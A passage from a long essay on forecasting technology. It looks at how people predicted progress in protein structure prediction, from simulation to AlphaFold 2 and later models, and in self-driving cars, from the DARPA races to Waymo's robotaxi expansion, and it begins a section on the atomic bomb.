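Anton's results show that simulation works for small proteins that fold quickly, but many proteins have several hundred amino acids and take far longer to fold.

Others thought biologists needed more known structures. Related proteins usually have similar shapes, so a modeller can use the known shape of one as a *template* for its relatives. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health began the Protein Structure Initiative, which paid laboratories to work out structures in bulk, ideally at least one for each protein family. It spent several hundred million dollars before it ended in 2015. The archive of known structures, the Protein Data Bank, grew steadily throughout,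 but templates could not help with proteins that had no relative in the archive.

The remaining possibility was that a better method was missing. The method that eventually ended the lack of progress relies on evidence from evolution. If a mutation makes one amino acid larger, the amino acid pressed against it often has to become smaller for the protein to keep working. Researchers can line up the sequences of the same protein from thousands of species (an *alignment*) and look for positions that change together, which are probably touching.

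Researchers tried this in the 1990s, but their statistics were too simple. One problem was that if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together without touching. From about 2011, several academic groups found better ways to pick out the pairs that really touch. The method also needs a great many sequences, which biologists could collect only after DNA sequencing became cheap. These sequences came from outside the field of structure prediction.

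### The scores from 2002 to 2020

The contest's hardest category, *free modelling*, covers proteins with no useful template. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi's essay on that year's contest, describes about ten years of almost complete stagnation before 2012. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018), the blogger automatic-ally gives the top scores for 2016 and 2018. The figures in the table are averages, except the last, which is a median.

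| Contest | Best score in free modelling | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| About 2002 to 2012 | Almost flat | Little |
| 2014 | Slightly higher | First evolutionary methods |
| 2016 | About 40 | Larger alignments, then deep learning |
| 2018 | About 58 | AlphaFold |
| 2020 | 87 | AlphaFold 2 |

After the 2016 contest, a forecaster could have estimated when the score would pass 90 by extending the average gain since 2012. That average was about ten points per contest, since AlQuraishi calls the 2018 gain of about 18 points about 1.8 times as large. At that rate, the score would pass 90 in 2026. But most of the rise from 2012 to 2016 came between 2014 and 2016, in a step that AlQuraishi says was about as large as the 2018 gain. With three more steps of 18 points, the score would have passed 90 in 2022. It actually did so in 2020, or slightly later for free modelling alone.

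A reader of the curve in 2016 would therefore have predicted the date to within about six years, better than any of the fusion forecasts from the 1970s. Before 2014, the same approach would have given no date. To see what was missing, the reader would have needed to know, besides the scores, that computers and the archive of structures had both grown throughout the flat decade, and that the score rose only after the evolutionary methods appeared. This was good evidence for a missing insight, and it was public in 2016, but it could not show whether the new method would stall at a score of 50 or 60.

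### AlphaFold in 2018, and a forecast that came true too soon

The 2018 winner, AlphaFold, came from the London laboratory DeepMind, which Google owns. It used neural networks to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, as Senior, Evans and colleagues describe in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. Earlier programs had mostly predicted only whether two amino acids touched. AlphaFold worked in three steps:

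1. From an alignment, a neural network estimated how probable each possible distance was for every pair of amino acids.
2. The program turned these probabilities into a single smooth function that was lowest when all the distances were likely.
3. Starting from a rough shape, it moved the chain downhill on this function until it could go no lower.

DeepMind had begun with a more complicated folding procedure and found halfway through the contest that the simple one was enough. AlQuraishi attributed about half of AlphaFold's gain to simple ideas like these and half to good engineering of the neural network. He also doubted that the team would have found these ideas without the staff and computers to try many others quickly. This is another case in which scale helped people find an idea.

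His essay forecast that if the trend continued, the average score might reach about 85 by 2022, after two more contests, and people could then call the problem of overall shape solved. He added that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue, "at least not without new conceptual breakthroughs". Waiting for more data would not help, because laboratories were not producing new structures at an increasing rate. automatic-ally, working from the same essay, simply calculated that about two more gains of the same size would bring the score to 100.

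AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020, one contest later. AlQuraishi's second essay gives its median score over all the proteins as 92.4. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains.

In the same essay, AlQuraishi wrote that his 2018 forecast had been wrong. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2's was 1.6 in 2020. Privately, he had expected that level of accuracy only at the end of the decade, and he might have said that nobody could reach it without simulating the physics. He recalled this afterward, but the forecast he recalled, like Wilbur Wright's of fifty years, turned out to be wrong. Janet Thornton of the European Bioinformatics Institute had been even more pessimistic. Freethink's *DeepMind AI cracks the code of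 protein structures* quotes her as having begun to think that the problem "would not get solved in my lifetime".

AlQuraishi also noted that the second-best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the whole field to be. His forecast therefore failed to predict one laboratory's progress but was fairly accurate for the other groups.

He explained the error by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones, a distinction that closely matches the one between a missing scale-up and a missing insight. He wrote that a scientific problem may take "a year, a decade, or a century" to solve. Protein structure was still a scientific problem, but he had assumed he could estimate how far off a solution was.

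### What AlphaFold 2 did differently

Earlier programs reduced an alignment to a table showing how strongly each pair of positions changed together. AlphaFold 2 keeps all the sequences. It uses *attention*, the central mechanism of the Transformer from translation research, to give more weight to the sequences most useful at each stage. It estimates the distances between amino acids from these sequences, then uses the distances to weight the sequences again. Finally, it places the chain in three dimensions and corrects it over several rounds.

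DeepMind also trained all of AlphaFold 2 at once. In the 2018 version, the network predicted distances and a separate program folded the chain, so the network never learned from errors in the final shape. In AlphaFold 2, an error in an atom's position leads to adjustments in every earlier stage.

The archive of known structures grew only a little between the 2018 and 2020 contests. Training AlphaFold 2 took 128 of Google's specialised chips several weeks, which AlQuraishi called a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for the problem. The improvement therefore came mainly from the method.

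### Retraining it on a fraction of the data

A team that included AlQuraishi later ran something close to one half of a swap test by giving the new method an old amount of data. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 from its published description and trained it from scratch, and their version matched the original. They then retrained it on random samples of the known structures, without the extra predicted structures used in the full training.

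They measured accuracy with lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 that checks whether the distances between nearby atoms are right.

| Program | Protein chains in training | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| First AlphaFold, 2018 | Over 100,000 | 0.62 |
| OpenFold | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| OpenFold | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| OpenFold | About 132,000 | 0.83 |

The new method roughly equalled the best program of 2018 when trained on less than 1% of the structures, and came close to its full accuracy with 7.6% of them. The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 entries around 2000. Many of those entries repeat the same protein, but biologists probably had enough structures by the early 2000s.

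The comparison with 2018 is inexact because the first AlphaFold's 0.62 comes from CASP proteins, while OpenFold's scores come from a different, probably easier set. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested many programs on both kinds of protein, and almost all did clearly worse on the CASP ones. This mismatch in test sets does not affect the conclusion that most of the structures were unnecessary, because the figures for 10,000 and 132,000 chains come from the same set.

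A random sample still contains most of the common types of shape, so Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole classes of shape from the training data to check whether OpenFold was only recognising familiar ones. After training almost entirely on proteins made of spiral segments, or almost entirely on those made of flat sheets, OpenFold still scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain both.

The test limited OpenFold to the number of structures available in the past but left everything else at modern scale. Its alignments came from databases of millions of sequences, which nobody had in 2000. The test does not show how well OpenFold would do with the sequences available then, which would have given a much weaker evolutionary signal.

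Enough computing power was probably available earlier than people might think. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after the equivalent of 1,500 hours on one graphics chip. According to *OpenProteinSet*, the team trained one version on 44 A100 chips. An A100 can do about 20 trillion to 300 trillion operations a second, depending on the precision required, so 1,500 hours amounts to at most 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²¹ operations. A computer with the speed IBM promised in 1999 could in theory have done them in between a day and three weeks. The first machine that fast ran in 2008. Someone with the right method could perhaps have trained a useful version then, if there were enough sequences to train it on.

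The other half of the swap test is to try the old method with new resources. The first AlphaFold used more than 100,000 protein chains and still fell far short, and the other groups in 2020 had the same archive as DeepMind. More structures did not make the older methods succeed. The evidence is weaker for simulation, because nobody has had enough computing power to simulate the folding of large proteins routinely.

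### A general design with more scale

AlphaFold 2 contains many parts that its designers built specially for proteins. If those parts were the missing insight, a program without them should fail. Wang and colleagues, who work at Apple, tried this with SimpleFold. It is a plain Transformer, much like the ones behind image generators, and uses no alignments. The team trained it like this:

1. Take the true positions of a protein's atoms, *x*, and a set of random positions, *e*. Mix them as *tx* + (1 − *t*)*e*, where *t* is between 0 and 1.
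2. Train the network to estimate *x* − *e*, the direction from the random positions to the true ones, from the mixture, *t* and the amino acid sequence.
3. To predict a new protein, start from random positions at *t* = 0 and follow the estimated direction in small steps until *t* = 1.

AlphaFold 2's designers built into the network the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. The SimpleFold team instead rotated the training examples at random so that their network would learn this from the data.

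The table gives average GDT_TS scores on 70 proteins from the 2020 contest. A *parameter* is a number that training adjusts, so the parameter count measures the size of the network.

| Program | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleFold | 100 million | 51.3 |
| SimpleFold | 360 million | 58.5 |
| SimpleFold | 1.6 billion | 63.0 |
| SimpleFold | 3 billion | 63.9 |
| AlphaFold 2 | – | 78.3 |

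SimpleFold improved with size, and on a second, easier set of proteins its largest version came close to AlphaFold 2, scoring 80.2 against 84.4. A general design with more scale can therefore reach most of the specialised program's accuracy. But the gap on the harder proteins is still large, and the last increase in size in the table added less than one point, even though the largest version also had over four times as much training data.

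SimpleFold, a general method, also could not have come before the specialised AlphaFold 2, because it depended on predicted structures. It learned from about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly nine million predicted by AlphaFold 2 and a similar program. It also relied on a language model that other researchers had trained on protein sequences. In 2018, a team with Apple's budget and this design would have had no such collection of predicted structures.

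Since then, other groups have gained more from scale. ESMFold2, which the Biohub institute in California released in May 2026, relies on a language model trained on billions of proteins. Its makers report that it beats DeepMind's later AlphaFold 3, especially at predicting how proteins fit together (Callaway and Naddaf 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). The computational biologist Martin Steinegger told Callaway and Naddaf that his biggest question was how well it handles proteins very different from known ones.

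General-purpose AI can now do some structure prediction too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents on proteins from the 2024 contest and barred them from using specialised neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 when it could consult databases of sequences and structures. Without them it averaged 24.1, not far above AlQuraishi's figure for random predictions. Even with databases, the agents averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score on proteins without a template, so knowledge of related structures still accounts for much of their success.

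In Zheng's test, the agents could check their work with Rosetta, an older modelling program, and with a traditional formula for the forces between atoms. When an agent had made two attempts at a protein, these tools were barely better than chance at picking the better one. Picking between two poor predictions is harder than recognising the true shape, but the result suggests that faster computers alone would not have been enough for simulation to succeed.

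### What the contest has not solved

AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a protein chain but does not show how the chain folds into it, which is the problem that Levinthal raised and that IBM hoped to study. In 2020 AlQuraishi called this a completely different problem, one that was still scientific and might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* compares the intermediate shapes that several programs produce while making a prediction with what experiments show about folding. On a question about a protein's folding behaviour with two possible answers, AlphaFold 2's intermediate shapes gave the right one only 61% of the time. EVfold, a much older program based on evolutionary data and a more realistic simulation, did as well as or better than several that use deep learning.

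Some proteins also have more than one shape. Researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 without any of the alternative shapes, and it then predicted 57% of them correctly. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that these successes mostly involved small or moderate changes in shape, and that the program consistently failed on proteins that refold into a very different structure.

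In 2020, AlQuraishi thought that most of the other open problems, such as predicting groups of proteins that bind together, had become engineering problems. By the next contest, in 2022, he told Nature (*After AlphaFold*) that some of the next problems would be harder. On that contest's proteins, a single run of AlphaFold 2 had an average score of 74.6, according to *OpenProteinSet*. So "solved" in 2020 did not mean that every later protein would be predicted correctly.

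Much of the contest now concerns such groups of proteins. At the 17th CASP, in Rome in November 2026, a Chinese team won several categories with a system that runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result, as 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Chinese-language Xinhua article.

### Marks for the three explanations

The marks below are for predicting the final shape of a single chain, since that is what the contest measured.

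| Forecaster | Diagnosis | Mark | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of simulation, about 2000 | Computing power is missing | Mostly wrong | None | Blank |
| Protein Structure Initiative, 2000 | Known structures are missing | Partly right | None | Blank |
| Evolutionary-method researchers, from about 2011 | A better way to use related sequences is missing | Right | None | Blank |
| AlQuraishi, 2018 | New ideas are missing; waiting for data will not help | Right | Overall shape by 2022, details by the late 2020s | Too late |

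Simulation is rated "mostly wrong" because a method that needed far less computing solved structure prediction first. Simulations on Anton did fold small proteins, so supporters were right in principle, and they may still be right about the folding process.

The Protein Structure Initiative was right that prediction needed a good collection of known structures, since every successful program has learned from one. But the OpenFold results suggest that laboratories had probably collected enough by about the time the initiative began. Its managers also expected modellers to predict a protein's structure by copying that of a relative. Later programs instead learned general patterns from the known structures, and could apply them to proteins with no known relative.

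Researchers working on evolutionary methods were right about what was missing, but they also needed cheap sequencing, graphics chips and the attention mechanism, all of which came from outside their field. In 2000, the field lacked several of these as well as the idea. By 2018 all three were available, and the remaining obstacle was an insight that DeepMind found within two years.

AlQuraishi's forecast was too late, unlike those of the fusion researchers of the 1970s, whose dates were decades too early. He knew that an idea was missing, and expected the field to take its usual time to find one.

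## Road trials and company deadlines: self-driving cars

In protein research, organisers chose the targets and hid the answers. Developers of self-driving cars faced a similar outside test only from 2004 to 2007, when the US government held three races for driverless vehicles. After that, companies tested their cars on roads they chose, reported the results themselves and announced when the public could ride. Nearly all of their dates were too early. But a well-known sceptic predicted in 2018 that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2032, and in September 2026 such taxis gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone.

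### Three races

In its defence law for 2001, Congress set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* says that by 2002 more than a decade of military funding had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes. The *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explains that researchers were using methods that needed a lot of computing and assumed that faster chips from outside the field would later speed up the vehicles. Rather than wait, DARPA offered a $1 million prize.

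| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 |
| November 2007 | 52 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 |

The best vehicle in 2004, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, went 7.4 miles before it left the track on a mountain bend and got stuck. A football-sized rock stopped another vehicle, and a third got tangled in wire. Nineteen months later Sandstorm completed the 2005 course and came second to Stanford University's Stanley, which averaged 19.1 miles an hour. All but two of the 23 vehicles in 2005 went farther than 7.4 miles (DARPA, 2006). Chips had improved only a little in that time, so the researchers who were waiting for faster chips had been wrong, at least about driving in deserts.

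The earlier desert races had no traffic, but in the 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, vehicles had to merge, overtake, park and take turns at junctions among each other and 30 cars driven by professionals. DARPA describes one robot nearly driving into a building and another pulling into a carport. According to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007), the car from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took Cornell's stopped car for a stationary object and pulled out to pass it. Cornell's car then started moving again and hit MIT's. Boss, built by Carnegie Mellon with General Motors (GM) and other companies, won the race.

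### Why a closed course looked like proof

DARPA concluded that the finishers had proved driving in cities without a human "could become a reality". Boss's builders went further in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), writing that the question was "no longer if vehicles will become autonomous" but when, and where to get one. In January 2008 GM's head of research, Larry Burns, said that driverless cars would be on the road around 2018 and that there were no technical obstacles. CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?*, which reported his forecast, suggested that the biggest obstacles could be regulation, liability, privacy and people's love of driving. Sebastian Thrun, who co-led the Stanford team, agreed that GM's goal was technically attainable but doubted the date because of regulation.

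The best distance in DARPA's trials had risen from 7 miles to 132 in a year and a half, and two years later robots were coping with traffic. They had performed most of the manoeuvres a learner driver must master, so they seemed to need only practice and refinement. The test was also fairer than the Georgetown translation demonstration, because DARPA set the course and gave the teams their routes only five minutes before the start.

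But the race could not show how often the cars would fail. The six finishers drove about 300 miles in total, and two collided. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. Boss had to use its error-recovery system 17 times in 52 miles. The course had no pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic.

Urmson and colleagues listed these gaps themselves. They wrote that nobody yet had a good enough model of the world for complex city driving, or a way to check that such a complicated system was safe. Their description of Boss also shows what was missing. Programmers had written its rules by hand. At a four-way stop, for example, Boss marked out an area behind each stop line, recorded when a front bumper entered it, and let the earliest arrival go first. If nobody moved for ten seconds, it crept forward. Its map of fixed obstacles did not distinguish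 a traffic cone from a parked car. The team expected machine learning to solve many of the remaining problems, because the necessary models were too complicated to write down.

This correctly identified a missing method, and it appeared in the same article as the claim that only the date was in doubt. The Stanford Racing Team had written on its website in 2007 that "much more research and development is needed".

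### Company dates and a sceptic's dates

In September 2012 California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a law allowing companies to test self-driving cars on public roads. Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012) quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that "you can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology. According to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), Google's evidence was that a dozen cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident.

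Many car and technology companies followed with their own dates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of twenty such predictions by executives. Eighteen of the dates had passed by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts none as met. Tesla was still missing its dates in 2025. In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. In November he changed the goal to doubling the fleet, which had started at about 30. He had also wanted to start services in six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla started none of these.

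On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dates, most of them in the form "no earlier than".

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | San Francisco, 2023 |
| The same in ten major cities | 2025 | 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 13 or 14 cities by September 2026 |
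| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet |

Brooks would dispute several of the outcomes. He says neither San Francisco service was truly driverless, because remote staff could help the cars. His prediction for ten cities also assumed that people would drive the same cars at other times, which has not happened.

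A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the technology arrives early, so delays, which were much more common, could not prove Brooks wrong. His riskiest prediction, the one for 2032, failed by about eight years. Brooks concedes that the service run by Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, "looks and feels like" what he described, though he argues that in 2018 "self-driving" meant no human control at all. That is a fair description of what companies had promised, but his table compared the service to an ordinary taxi ride and did not mention remote staff, so Waymo had met the table's standard.

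Sceptics also read too much into a single failure. In 2023 a car run by GM's subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise stopped operating. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) said that sceptics might have felt "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The press had drawn a similar conclusion when Langley's aeroplane fell into the Potomac. But Waymo, which had a different design, kept expanding.

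### Rare events and the distance needed for proof

Most driving is routine. The difficulty is the *long tail*, the huge number of odd situations that are each very rare but common when taken together. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. It will meet some odd situation about every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing will turn up about 100 kinds, and if engineers fix them all, 99% of the kinds will remain.

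Brooks gives an example from his own street, where a delivery truck was parked on a steep hill while its driver loaded a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in its way each time. A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests piled up and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service.

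Proving that a car handles the long tail well enough takes an enormous distance. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far:

1. Let *F* be the chance of a fatal crash in one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Fn*).
2. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, the distance must be so long that a car with rate *F* would get through it without a fatal crash only 5% of the time. So e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05.
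3. This gives *Fn* = 3.0, or *n* = 3 ÷ *F*. The car has to drive about three times the average distance between fatal crashes.
4. Americans suffer 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. The car therefore needs about 275 million miles without a death.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and even a single death along the way would increase the distance required. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years.

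The same formula shows how little Google's mileage proved. An average American driver has a better than even chance of going 300,000 miles without a reported crash, so Google's record in 2012 was consistent with a car that drove no better than a person, and even with one that crashed five times as often. By 2015 the company's cars had driven 1.3 million miles with eleven crashes and no deaths. At 95% confidence, that record could not rule out a death rate 200 times the human one.

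Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. Ten years later, fleets are large enough to do it after release. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites Bloomberg estimates totaling more than 3,600 Waymo cars. At the pace in Kalra and Paddock's example, these cars would cover 275 million miles in about four months, and at a quarter of that pace in about a year and a half. But that proof would come too late to help anyone decide whether to allow the cars, and every big software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

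### What else contemporaries could look at

Test miles were too few, and a trained operator nearly always sat at the wheel, ready to take over. A clean record therefore reflected how the car and the operator performed together. Companies also chose the test roads.

California requires companies that test there to report *disengagements*, when the software hands over control or the operator takes it. A commenter in an online discussion, calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, cites 2024 figures of about 10,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,000 for Zoox, which Amazon owns, to argue that Brooks was wrong not to count such cars as self-driving. The figures are misleading as a ranking because they make Zoox look nearly three times as good as Waymo. At the end of 2025, Zoox served only small parts of two cities, and Brooks put it about two years behind. A company that tests on harder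 streets, or tells its operators to take over sooner, reports worse numbers. Disengagements also don't include requests for remote help. Brooks says that people believe these happen every few miles, and the companies do not publish the figure.

Demonstrations were even weaker evidence, since the company decided what to show. A forecaster in the 2010s would have learned more from the number of miles a company's cars had driven with no driver inside, on routes chosen by paying passengers, which was zero for most companies.

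### Did the roadmap run out?

In 2020, after developers had missed many deadlines, Evans suggested that they might be taking the wrong approach. A breakthrough in machine learning in 2013 had clearly shown them how to get from cars that did not work at all to cars that worked fairly well, but the last 10% might take 90% of the effort and "might need something different". Evans compared the developers to Hiram Maxim, who was stuck with steam while waiting for the petrol engine. The comparison is doubtful, because Maxim lacked a method of control rather than an engine. Still, Evans was clear that more of the known approach might not be enough.

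By late 2026 Waymo had gone far past the point where Evans thought progress might stop. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities with public service that month, while Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas. In January, Brooks had thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten by the end of the year. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Denver, one of the new cities, is the first on Waymo's list with regular heavy snow.

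This does not show whether Waymo got there by scale or with new ideas. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's own researchers, gives some evidence. The researchers trained 84 Transformer models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model was given five seconds of traffic and predicted where eight road users would go over the next eleven seconds. The predictions improved steadily with the computing power used in training, much as they do in language models.

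The researchers then had the models drive a simulated car through 30-second scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell as computing power grew. This matters because many researchers had found that models that predict traffic better do not necessarily drive better.

The curve fitted to the number of failures has the form *aCᵇ* + *K*, where *C* is the computing power and *b* is negative. The first term shrinks as *C* grows, but *K* is a floor that remains. If the floor is real, Evans was right, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their predictions levelled off because the data set was too small, its examples overlapped, and the models received only a simplified description of each scene. They also warn that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to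 establish a law.

They found that, for a given computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and used much more of the budget on examples. They suggest that models need the extra data to learn the less common kinds of driving. Their data covered 5.6 million miles, over which average American drivers would have 0.06 deaths. So the study shows that scale improves driving in general, but it provides little evidence about the rarest and worst events.

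### Cameras or lidar

Waymo and Tesla, the two best-known companies, disagreed about what was missing. Boss relied on *lidar*, which measures distances by bouncing laser light off objects, together with radar and a detailed map of the lanes. Waymo still uses that combination, plus cameras. Tesla uses only cameras, without detailed maps.

Tesla argues that people drive with their eyes, so a neural network should be able to drive with cameras once it has learned from enough video. Tesla can collect that video from its customers' cars, and a car that needs no special map could drive anywhere. This argument implies that scale is what's missing. The argument for lidar is that measuring distance directly is more reliable than estimating it from a picture, especially in the dark. A map also gives the car information about the road in advance. But lidar makes the car more expensive, and the company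 must make and maintain a map for every city.

At the end of 2025, Waymo served five cities with nobody in the driver's seat, while Tesla's service in Austin still carried a human monitor. By October, Tesla had reported at least seven accidents there. Lidar and maps had therefore produced a working taxi first. That does not prove that cameras alone cannot do the job, because the companies differ in many other ways, including how long they have been trying. A swap test would mean taking the lidar off a Waymo and counting the extra failures.

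Baniodeh and colleagues offer some support for Tesla's belief in the value of data. Models trained only on the movements of other road users still learned to predict the Waymo car's movements. Ten miles of watching others improved the models as much as two to three miles of demonstration by a trained driver. But Waymo's sensors had recorded all of those miles, so the result has no bearing on whether cameras are enough.

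### What held the cars back

Regulation explains little of the delay. GM's spokesmen and Thrun expected it to be the main obstacle, but California allowed testing in 2012 and the cars were still not ready. Permits mattered more later, when the authorities acted against Cruise and when Tesla could not get approval in other cities.

In 2007 the missing piece was a method, and engineers knew roughly what they needed but could not have bought it. Boss's team reported that the car's ten computers had "ample processing power", so more computing would not have helped its hand-written rules. This is one half of a swap test, and it shows that the old method failed for reasons other than a lack of resources. The learning methods that replaced the rules came largely from image recognition and translation, and relied on faster chips.

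Waymo's results suggest that from about 2013 the main obstacle was the scale of data, testing and engineering for rare events. But nobody has published a test of 2013 software on today's data, and some of the progress may have come from Transformers, which were invented in the meantime. Cost now limits how fast the service spreads. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, and the company spends some of what it saves on drivers' wages on remote helpers, cleaners and recovery workers. Brooks expects how often people have to intervene to determine whether robotaxis make a profit.

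| Forecaster | Diagnosis | Mark | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military researchers, before 2004 | Faster chips will bring faster vehicles | Wrong for deserts | None | Blank |
| GM, 2008 | The technology is nearly there; the obstacles are human | Wrong | Around 2018 | Wrong |
| Urmson and colleagues, 2009 | Better models of the world are missing, probably learned ones | Right | None | Blank |
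| Google, 2012 | None stated | Blank | Within five years | Wrong |
| Brooks, 2018 | None stated | Blank | Limited service not before 2021, full service not before 2032 | Right, then wrong |
| Evans, 2020 | The known approach may stop short | Probably wrong | None | Blank |
| Tesla, 2025 | Cameras and more data will do | Not yet known | 500 cars in Austin that year | Wrong |

Evans was probably wrong about taxis in mapped cities. The question is still open for private cars that can drive anywhere in any weather. The executives had the worst record on dates, and they also needed to sell cars and please investors.

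Brooks did much better than they did, though he didn't say what was missing. He based his forecasts on how slowly new technologies had spread during his 42 years in the field. This worked well for the number of cities, which depends on money and logistics, but badly for the date of the first full service, which depended on how fast one company's software improved.

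## Government programmes that bet on scale: the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the war on cancer

Sometimes a government decides that a technology lacks only money and organisation, and then supplies both. These programmes come closest to testing whether such a diagnosis is right, which was not possible for the 1976 fusion plan because it was never fully funded. The United States did this for the atomic bomb from 1941, for the Moon landing from 1961 and for cancer from 1971. The first two succeeded within eight years. The third did not deliver the cure that its supporters had promised.

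### Moonshine

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. The year before, researchers at his laboratory in Cambridge had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. With protons of a million electronvolts, the experimenters put in nearly six million times as much energy as they got out.

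*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects the responses of other scientists. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, was unsure of success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", so he thought the missing piece was scale-up. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that charged particles looked hopeless, but that somebody might one day find a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no electric charge, so the released neutrons could set off further reactions. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the same idea and applied for a patent on it that spring.

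Clarke's charge that Rutherford showed a failure of imagination is only partly fair. Rutherford limited his 1933 remark to present means and "present knowledge", and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if somebody could produce them using little energy. Badash and colleagues add, however, that he expected the nucleus to go on absorbing more energy than it released.

Landau and Szilard had described the missing reaction, but neither knew which element would provide it. Szilard wanted to test the elements one by one, but British physicists were not enthusiastic. He tried indium himself, gave up, and on 21 December 1938 wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, which is roughly half as heavy. The uranium nucleus had split in two, a process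 that physicists soon named fission. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons years earlier but thought it was making new, heavier elements.

Badash and colleagues conclude that nobody had foreseen fission, and that the optimists of the previous decades had counted on improving known processes. The discovery itself needed little money. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for the next experiment, which tested whether splitting uranium released neutrons. The experiment took one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. The new idea worked with the old resources, which is the half of a swap test that points to a missing insight.

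### When the bomb became a matter of scale

Fission made a bomb conceivable, but physicists did not yet know whether one would work. A few weeks before the radium experiment, Szilard had urged Fermi, by then in New York, to keep the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. By April, teams in Paris and New York had measured between 2 and 3.5 new neutrons per fission. Fermi later recalled that a slightly different number could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible.

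One event cannot show whether ten per cent was a bad estimate. Fermi changed his mind when the neutrons appeared and went on to build the first reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942.

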